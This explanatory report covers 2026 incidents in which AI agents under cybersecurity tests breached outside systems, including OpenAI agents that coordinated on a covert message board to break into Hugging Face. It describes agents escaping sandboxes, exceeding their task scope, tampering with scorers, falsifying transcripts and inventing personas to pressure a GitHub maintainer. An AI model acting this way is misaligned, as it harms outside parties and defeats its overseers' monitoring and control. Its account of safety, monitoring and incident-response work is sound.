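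Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable in principle. Agents that can't complete a task often look for another way, so this check reduces their motive to escape, misuse a channel or exceed the scope. OpenAI's data support the rule. The test behind the July break-in had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Part of that difference may be because agents spend more time on hard tasks.

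The standards also call for every prompt to state the model's scope as an instruction. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access" because the instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open. Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, and thinks this may have led the model to doubt that the systems it found were real. The rule mainly addresses models using access beyond its intended scope, but it also provides a second defense when a connection is left open by mistake.

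Finally, a monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. This can limit the damage from any of the four failures.

Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had resumed outside cybersecurity tests with these practices in place and was following them internally. It did not name the partners that had agreed to the practices or describe any independent check. It said that on its own systems, a new classifier blocks an apparent escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent evaluations run with its own sandbox software and found no escapes. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. It was still fixing the misconfigurations,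 and some high-risk training environments remained paused.

Tests that require internet access are an exception to the isolation rule. For those, Anthropic plans to work with each tester to find out whether the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its scope.

### OpenAI's plan of action

OpenAI's plan, published on August 26, covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Its technical report lists many of the measures under "Changes made," although their descriptions show that some were still in development. A week earlier, OpenAI had written that a significant number of Astra's training and testing runs remained paused until they met the new requirements.

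| Measure | Failure it addresses | What is known about its use |
|---|---|---|
| No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk runs, apart from a controlled cache | Open paths | An agent found a gap on September 20; OpenAI then added two independent blocks |
| Virtual machines and two separate layers of network control | Escapes | OpenAI's agents later escaped some virtual machines; OpenAI reports fixes |
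| Restricting or replacing shared services | Permitted channels used for something else | OpenAI removed the package service from this environment; agents later found flaws in the remaining services |
| Regular attacks by OpenAI's own models | Open paths and escapes | OpenAI ran a large exercise and reserved computing power for more |
| Training models to stop or ask when a task is broken | Access used beyond its scope | OpenAI was still expanding this in late August |
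| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | All four | OpenAI reported full coverage of frontier reinforcement learning and evaluations by October 30 |
| Power to stop a run quickly | Limits the damage from all four | The automatic stop failed on September 20 |

The ban on indirect access closely resembles Lampson's transitivity rule, since an agent can use the connections of any service it can reach. The September 20 incident was an early test of the ban. Kahn notes that it was the first unauthorized internet access OpenAI had disclosed since announcing its security improvements on August 18. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by the same route. OpenAI designed each of the two new blocks to be sufficient on its own.

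Under the plan, staff should pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity is a false alarm. On September 20, a monitor raised an alert within about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. The main weakness was in stopping the run, which the company could have tested without a model.

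The monitoring measure has apparently progressed furthest. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that it now also covers internal use of Codex. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented sandboxing as the main protection during research, and alignment tests and close monitoring as protections for internal deployment.

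Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and Diario TI reports that outside evaluators have warned that they have not verified all the fixes. OpenAI intends to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access," but it has not explained what those safeguards would have to achieve, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

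## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

From July 11 to July 13, 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI did not connect the agents to the break-in until July 20, although its staff had seen signs of trouble since late May. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an attack without authorization.

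Most of the public record comes from OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on August 26. Wijk and Cotra of METR wrote the second report with Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. It examines what the agents did and why, but concentrates on July 7 to July 13, so the account of the earlier warnings and of OpenAI's response depends on OpenAI's own statements.

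### Warnings before the breach

On May 12, an agent in training needed a file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note in OpenAI's package service asking for it. The next day, other agents found notes like this one and began to leave their own. The agents were working on separate tasks, and OpenAI had not intended them to communicate.

By May 26, agents had also used the package service to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. The company's report mentions no action in response.

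OpenAI kept training models in this environment, which may have made the problem worse. It later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack. During that run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes training reinforced this behavior and probably made the model more likely to come up with the idea of a message board when it later took the test.

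That test was ExploitGym, in which a model must turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. On June 26, agents taking it gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning of OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

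The agents continued for another week, until their traffic overwhelmed the package service late on July 4. While restoring it on July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of it and created their own account. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and reported it to the service's developer. It brought a rebuilt version online on July 6 and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

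OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at the time or understand its significance. But an internal team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it again on June 27.

### From the restart to the breach

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. The earliest transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined begin at around 21:00 UTC on July 7. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached a public website just after midnight on July 8. By that evening, they had a new message board. Using it required only the basic permissions that agents needed to install software, so the repairs of July 5 and 6 had not prevented this.

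On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked that attempt, but the agent then got out through the package service.

On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online and shared them on the message board. Agents began extracting confidential data from a Hugging Face server early the next morning and were running their own commands there by the afternoon. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. They ran code on 41 production servers in all and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application that Modal, a cloud computing company, hosted for a customer. They stored files in a stranger's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.

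Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or the software it distributes. At that point, the company was still investigating whether the agents had reached partner or customer data.

Many of the agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs unexpectedly. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Neither report describes anyone at OpenAI noticing the attack while it was happening.

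### How OpenAI learned of its role

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI found the answer through an alert about a different attack. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, its security tool flagged unusual activity by agents inside OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents gained administrator-level control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. They also read 956 stored secrets, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for the monitoring tool itself. OpenAI does not report that agents used those credentials to interfere with the tool, but an intruder with them might be able to.

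On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them while responding to a break-in on its systems. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service during its investigation. The two companies were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced this on July 21.

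The table shows what OpenAI could see at each stage and how long it then took to make the connection:

| Date | What OpenAI could see | What it did | Days until July 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | No action reported | 55 |
| June 27 | An alert about network scanning, traced to ExploitGym | Let the run continue | 23 |
| July 5 | Agents in control of the package service | Rebuilt the service and resumed tests on July 7 | 15 |
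| July 11 | No reported alert as the breach began | Nothing | 9 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face's disclosure | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 | 4 |
| July 19 | An alert about agents in its own infrastructure | Stopped the test and investigated | 1 |

OpenAI took nine days to discover the breach itself. Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they first got in. The 55 and 23 days measure how long OpenAI had evidence that agents were crossing boundaries. Nobody could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face from a few notes in May. By July 5, however, the company knew that agents in this test had taken over an internal service, and all the runs that attacked Hugging Face began after OpenAI decided to restart.

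### The outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 30 and August 16. They took no payment but, by their estimate, used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, and they spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. Their agreement let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report except descriptions of the scope and terms of their work. They say that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

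About 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on OpenAI's research prototype, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attack began as an attempt to cheat on the test. Each ExploitGym task requires the agent to retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof that its attack worked. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to attack in the required way. Within hours, agents with impossible tasks had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they had concluded from a published paper about the benchmark that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. Hundreds of agents therefore worked together on ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and many attacked Hugging Face hoping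 to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have gotten a perfect score just by submitting the answers they already had.

OpenAI explains the motive slightly differently, saying the agents were looking for solutions to steal. The investigators analyzed 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and estimate that about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators had little time to check these classifications and say the two motives often overlapped. Either way, the agents were trying to get a high score, and nothing in the findings suggests that they had a grievance against Hugging Face.

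Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but such concerns rarely changed what they did. A few held back from particular steps, and one refused to take part. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first dropped the idea. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

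Some agents also falsified their own transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent made one or more commands appear to have a false result. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning showed that they meant to fool the automated scorer, not people, though a human reviewer would read the same transcripts. The search missed some known cases, so the true share is probably higher. The investigators also could not rule out subtler falsification.

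OpenAI's report is hard to reconcile with this finding. The company writes that it observed attempts to manipulate these records, but that none "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see." The two statements could both be true if the logs accurately recorded false results, or if OpenAI was referring to different logs. OpenAI doesn't explain which, and the investigators had not seen its report before they published theirs.

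### What the investigators could not check

Wijk and colleagues were allowed to answer seven questions about which models took part, what they did and why. They were not allowed to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security compromise, or how the company handled its own investigation. They also could not investigate whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern or how it arose in training. The period they reviewed ended on July 13, before the agents attacked OpenAI's infrastructure. After the incident, OpenAI closed off access to the research prototype, including for Wijk and colleagues.

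The investigators also had limited time, originally only two days. For the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that this set contained about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, which it had found by searching for agents that used the message board.

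The investigators then checked how complete this larger collection was by tracing 100 randomly chosen messages back to their senders. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely sender for six more. They first learned of the falsified transcripts on this third visit. If they had left after the two days originally planned, the public might never have heard about those transcripts.

Three people couldn't have read this much material even with more time. Many transcripts run to millions of tokens (the small chunks of text a model processes), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They found it unreliable because it made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent with stolen credentials had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description,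 and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators never caught it lying about the evidence, but they were not confident they would have noticed. The figure of 700 attackers depends on Sol's reading of the transcripts, whereas a simple text search found nearly all of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. The quotations and the broad course of events are also more reliable than the 700 figure, because the investigators could read selected passages themselves.

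The investigators also disclosed that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that its staff knew a damaging report could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. These concerns influenced some decisions during drafting and redaction, although the investigators stand by their conclusions.

### The four premises in this case

The argument for trusting developers depends on tests revealing dangerous abilities before they cause harm. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to learn how well its models could attack software, but it learned much more from the break-in than it could have from the scores. The test gave each agent a separate task, so it could not measure what hundreds of agents might achieve by sharing discoveries.

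The scores were also open to doubt, because an agent could get full marks without attacking anything. OpenAI's models have answered all but 22% of the tasks correctly at least once. If the benchmark's creators are right that at least 30% are impossible, the models must have answered some impossible tasks correctly, presumably by cheating. The creators' estimate could also be too high.

OpenAI's attempt to find the models' maximum ability increased the danger. It let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow, and agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the message board.

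The second premise, confinement, failed at several points. Neither the network controls nor the virtual machine contained the agents. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but they all used the same service, which was not designed to prevent its users from communicating. Fixing one flaw in that service still left agents able to find another.

The third premise was about noticing failures, and OpenAI's monitoring worked better than its response to the alerts. The monitoring systems raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19, all for real problems. On June 27, staff recognized what the agents were doing but did not think it serious enough to stop. On July 5, they closed the way in and repaired the damage, roughly as they might have after a break-in by a human. But they left in place the model that had learned to look for such openings, and the test that gave it a reason to. OpenAI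 now says that responding to this kind of behavior can require alignment and safety specialists as well as security staff.

OpenAI also argues that the safeguards on its public products would have made a difference. According to its report:

- its classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe;
- "auto-review," in which a second model checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested;
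- its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

These claims are plausible, but they come from OpenAI's own analysis after the event, and OpenAI describes the auto-review result as preliminary. The claim about classifiers is irrelevant here because OpenAI switches them off for this kind of test. The claim about monitoring matters more, because monitoring can be used during a test without lowering the score. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of models that its staff used for coding, but had paid less attention to training and testing. Even so, paging the security team would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run, and on June 27 someone who received an alert identified the cause and let the run continue.

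OpenAI did best on the fourth premise, that the developer reports what it knows. It told Hugging Face on July 20, the day it discovered that its own agents were responsible for the breach, and told the public a day later. In August it published a timeline of its mistakes and acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." The full report came 36 days after the first announcement, which is reasonable for such a complicated investigation. But honesty could not make up for the earlier failures, because OpenAI had nothing to tell Hugging Face about the breach until it knew its agents were responsible.

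Outsiders may still learn more about the incident. Axios reported in August that the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed OpenAI about it, and that other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve internal documents.

### An ordinary security failure, or ability outrunning control?

Experts disagreed about what the break-in meant even before OpenAI published its technical report. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He said it had cheated using methods that were not new in themselves, and that letting it get so far was "probably slightly reckless." Stephen Casper of Harvard said the system appeared to be neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. On this view, the incident was mostly an ordinary security failure during a test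 with safeguards off, and better security practice would have prevented it.

Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the security company Abundant Security, agreed that OpenAI should probably have cut the test off from the outside world. But he called the testing itself "totally normal" and said people in the field had been doing it for years. The models had since become capable enough for a failed test to cause real damage. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research rejected the idea that the agents had merely followed instructions, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

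Later evidence supports Hobbhahn's account of the instructions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' prompts included an instruction to use only the flaw they had been given, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. But Woodward is right that the agents were trying to pass the test.

Much evidence also supports calling the incident an ordinary failure. OpenAI created the weak point, the package service, and kept going after two clear warnings. The July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems exploited a publicly known flaw. OpenAI leans toward this view in places, describing the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

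This explanation doesn't cover the first week of July well. OpenAI found the intrusion, removed the shared credentials, closed the known flaw, rebuilt the service and blocked several kinds of request. A competent security team might take the same steps against a human attacker. But agents were back on the internet about three hours after the first of the new runs began, and within days they had found further flaws that nobody had known about.

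The prototype's unusual training, which emphasized persistence and teamwork, explains some of this. But a few agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public, also joined in, and one of them repeated the attack on a Hugging Face server. These agents were running without the safeguards that customers get. Ordinary precautions might well have prevented this break-in, but a developer that relies on fixing flaws after its agents find them will need to fix them faster than the agents can exploit them.

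## Incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, 2026, prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. On July 23, it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had found six runs, across three incidents, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had not noticed any of the break-ins at the time, and neither had the first two affected organizations it reached or Irregular, the company that built the tests.

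All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompts put no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. These incidents were misconfigurations rather than escapes, because Claude didn't have to break out of anything. The models ran without the classifiers that protect released versions, but they had their usual safety training.

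### How the models responded to signs that their targets were real

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, accounted for four of the six runs. The fictional company in its exercise had almost the same name as a real one. When the model couldn't get the flag from the simulated company, it found the real one online and attacked it. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In one run it also deleted a user's account. In all four runs the model recognized that the system was real but continued the attack, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

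Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It expected the fictional company's computers to install the package, but 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely scan new packages. One of these companies leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into its database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay," but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

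The third model was an internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5. Partway through the exercise, the test environment automatically shut down the model's target. The model searched for the target, reached the internet and ran several checks to determine whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet and broke into a company's system, mistaking it for another contestant's target. It stopped when it later recognized that the company was real.

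In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but it cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. Its later experiments supported that caution. When Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it had recognized the company and let it take up to ten more actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. If every further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would need about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

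### The incident that the review missed

On September 9 Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which happened in January with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit because it could no longer complete the task. The quit command didn't work because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to quit seven more times. It also looked for other ways to get the flag, found a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

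Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the others, largely because the model tried to stop. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University quoted in CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, described the model as "fundamentally confused about what is happening." But the test environment failed at least as badly as in the other incidents, because one mistake let the model reach outsiders and another kept it working after it had asked to stop.

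The July review used AI agents to search the transcripts, and it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

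### How often this happens

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, or about four per 100,000. If the six cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for random variation, would be roughly 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000.

The cases weren't independent, because four of them came from a single exercise and the same coincidence of names. The total might have been two if Irregular had chosen a different name for its fictional company, or over forty if Anthropic had run that exercise ten times as often. Counting incidents instead of runs is fairer and gives three in 141,006, or about two per 100,000, with a range of roughly 0.4 to 6. Three incidents are still too few to support a forecast.

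The number of runs is as much of a problem as the number of cases. The 141,006 runs were those in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but the review left out others that should have been included. Using Anthropic's wider search, the rate would be seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. That is nearly 3,000 times lower than the first figure, although the models' behavior was almost exactly the same. Most of the added transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to attack anyone.

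It would be more useful to know how often a run combines an open connection with a task the model can't finish, and how often the model then attacks outsiders. The first rate depends on the people who build the tests, who can change it quickly, while the second depends on the model. When Anthropic later simulated such conditions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The overall rate is therefore probably low more because the conditions rarely arose than because the model showed restraint.

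### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." It reasoned that the models had some reason to think real systems were simulated, because it had told them they had no internet access. On August 31, Anthropic added two alignment problems to this explanation: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In its September assessment, Anthropic calls these problems biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed."

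To study the bias, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the computer outputs that the model had seen during its run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated new evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Part of this gap arises because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model could ignore the issue, as it did in 27% of its actions. But that difference doesn't explain the remaining 72%, in which the model described what it saw as part of the simulation.

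Anthropic also replayed the run with stronger signs that the systems were real. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, it wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11% without the stronger signs. It went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. If it had attacked mainly because it falsely believed the systems weren't real, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

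The belief mattered to some extent. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the model was dealing with a live system on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. A reminder about which systems were in scope also helped, but its effect faded. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since.

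Opus 4.7 responded instead to evidence about permission. It already accepted that the company was real, so further proof changed little. In replays from points during the attack, it took some action against the company's systems about 69% of the time. After Anthropic added a notice to the company's system forbidding access, this fell to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero. When Anthropic asked the model whether it had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given it, the model always conceded that nobody had.

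Anthropic also looked for hidden doubt in the models' internal activity. It found weak signs that Mythos 5 was less confident that it was in a simulation than its output indicated, but considers these results inconclusive.

The operational explanation still accounts for much of what happened. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. When it replayed the research model's run with a permitted way to quit, the model abandoned the task every time within four turns of losing its target. But an open connection alone doesn't explain why Mythos 5 continued despite evidence that fresh copies of the same model could interpret correctly. Fixing only the connection would have left that tendency in place for the next environment with a gap in it.

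### Why the audits gave no warning

Anthropic tests each model for misaligned behavior before release, but acknowledged that this auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." The company had seen milder versions of both problems and described them in system cards. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's scope.

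The audits also failed to settle which of two versions of Mythos 5 Anthropic should choose. One was trained on tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle and giving up, and the other was not. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the chosen version.

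Anthropic has since added tests modeled on the summer's incidents. The table shows how often Mythos 5 and two newer models misbehaved in them:

| Simulated test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise with no solution inside its scope | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to escape the sandbox during a coding task | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on Hugging Face in a simplified copy of the July incident | 0% | 0% | 0% |

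The newer models did better, but progress hasn't been steady. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is older than Mythos 5, tried to escape in 70% of the coding tests. The percentages don't predict what the models would do in real use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, and the newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

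Anthropic had deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, and that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs of the Hugging Face scenario. This supports Anthropic's view that reward hacking during training can make a model more willing to attack outsiders. It also makes the zeros for that scenario more informative, because it shows that the scenario can detect such a model. But Anthropic designed all these tests after it knew what had gone wrong, so they cannot show whether its audits would catch a failure that nobody has seen yet.

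### METR's investigation

Nearly all the evidence about why the models acted as they did in these four incidents comes from Anthropic. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its account of that run. It also hired METR to investigate all four incidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak with employees, who may share confidential information.

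A search found no published report from this investigation, though METR has published other work on Anthropic in the meantime. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal risk report. The Indian Express notes that METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving is also separate from the incident investigation. METR's own tests could fail in the same way, but in August METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of them had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

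### A testing firm that developers share

Irregular built the environments in all four Anthropic incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. OpenAI also used the firm to test GPT-6 Astra, in sandboxes that Irregular described as offline. Anthropic had also believed its tests were offline, and told its models so, until it read the transcripts, though nothing in its account suggests that OpenAI's tests had the same fault.

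Developers benefit from sharing a specialist, but its mistakes can affect all of them. Anthropic values outside partners because they offer an independent view of its models and more varied tests than it could build alone. A firm that works for several developers can also fix a fault once for all of them. In January, the early Opus 4.6 found a route to the internet that the research model also found in April or later, during a different exercise, so one fault affected at least two exercises and lasted for months. If another developer's models had run in that environment, they could have used the same route, regardless of that developer's own security.

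Clean results from several developers are less reassuring when those developers use the same firm. If they all rely on the same environments and assurances, their results are not fully independent. Anthropic now requires testers to verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, which would help if developers also checked for themselves.

There is much less evidence about Google and Meta. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, lists a case involving Meta's Muse Spark model among the incidents that exposed weaknesses in test environments and access controls. A search found no first-hand account of that case, and no account of any such incident at Google. It is therefore unclear whether Muse Spark used access that had been left open or broke through a restriction, and whether Irregular was involved. The lack of detail does not show that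 Google and Meta contain their models better, since Anthropic did not know about its own incidents until it looked for them.

### The UK AI Security Institute's trial

In the Anthropic incidents, models reached the internet after being told they had no access to it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) incident in July was different because AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. No agent escaped the sandbox or tried to. The trial therefore provides evidence about how models use the access they are given, but little evidence about whether a sandbox can confine them.

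AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks, with the developers' cybersecurity classifiers off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
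| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages are no more reliable as general rates than Anthropic's one in 23,500. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. An agent also left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages and did so, so one run could influence later ones. The five other models averaged fewer than nine runs each, too few to show that any of them would not take such actions.

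In the most serious case, the Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but noted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

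AISI accepts some of the blame. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought models with safety training would need that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behavior, because agents also went outside the rules in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

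In its September assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic wrote that Claude had never tried to hide what it had done or coordinate with other agents. The assessment did not cover AISI's trial, in which Mythos 5 did try to hide what it had done by editing its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public.

AISI and Anthropic published further analysis of the GitHub attack on October 23. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 kept going even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. But in Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident, one unambiguous statement had been enough to keep the model from carrying out its original plan. Clear warnings evidently don't always stop Mythos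 5, so developers cannot rely on them as a safeguard.

AISI found similar behavior in a newer model from another company. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports on a full simulation, which put no real system at risk. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they install or depend on. A pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers off, completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

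In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Sol was much more inclined than Astra to attack the surrounding systems. The two sets of tests may have given the models different incentives to attack. But AISI counted only completed attacks, so its figures reflect skill as well as inclination. AISI would have seen the same results if both models had tried equally often and Astra had succeeded between four and five times as often. Counting failed attempts too would show how much of the difference comes from Astra's greater skill.

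## Whether developers notice failures in their own systems

Anthropic did not notice its models' break-ins until it went looking for them in July, while OpenAI's staff saw warnings in June and July but misjudged them. The two companies went wrong at different stages. Noticing a failure and dealing with it takes four steps:

- **Recording:** the developer keeps a log or transcript of what the agent did.
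- **Flagging:** a monitor or a person picks out that record as worth a closer look.
- **Understanding:** someone works out what happened and how serious it is.
- **Acting:** someone stops the run, repairs the fault or warns the people affected.

A company remains unaware of a problem if it fails to record, flag or understand it, but a company that understands the problem and fails to act knowingly lets it continue.

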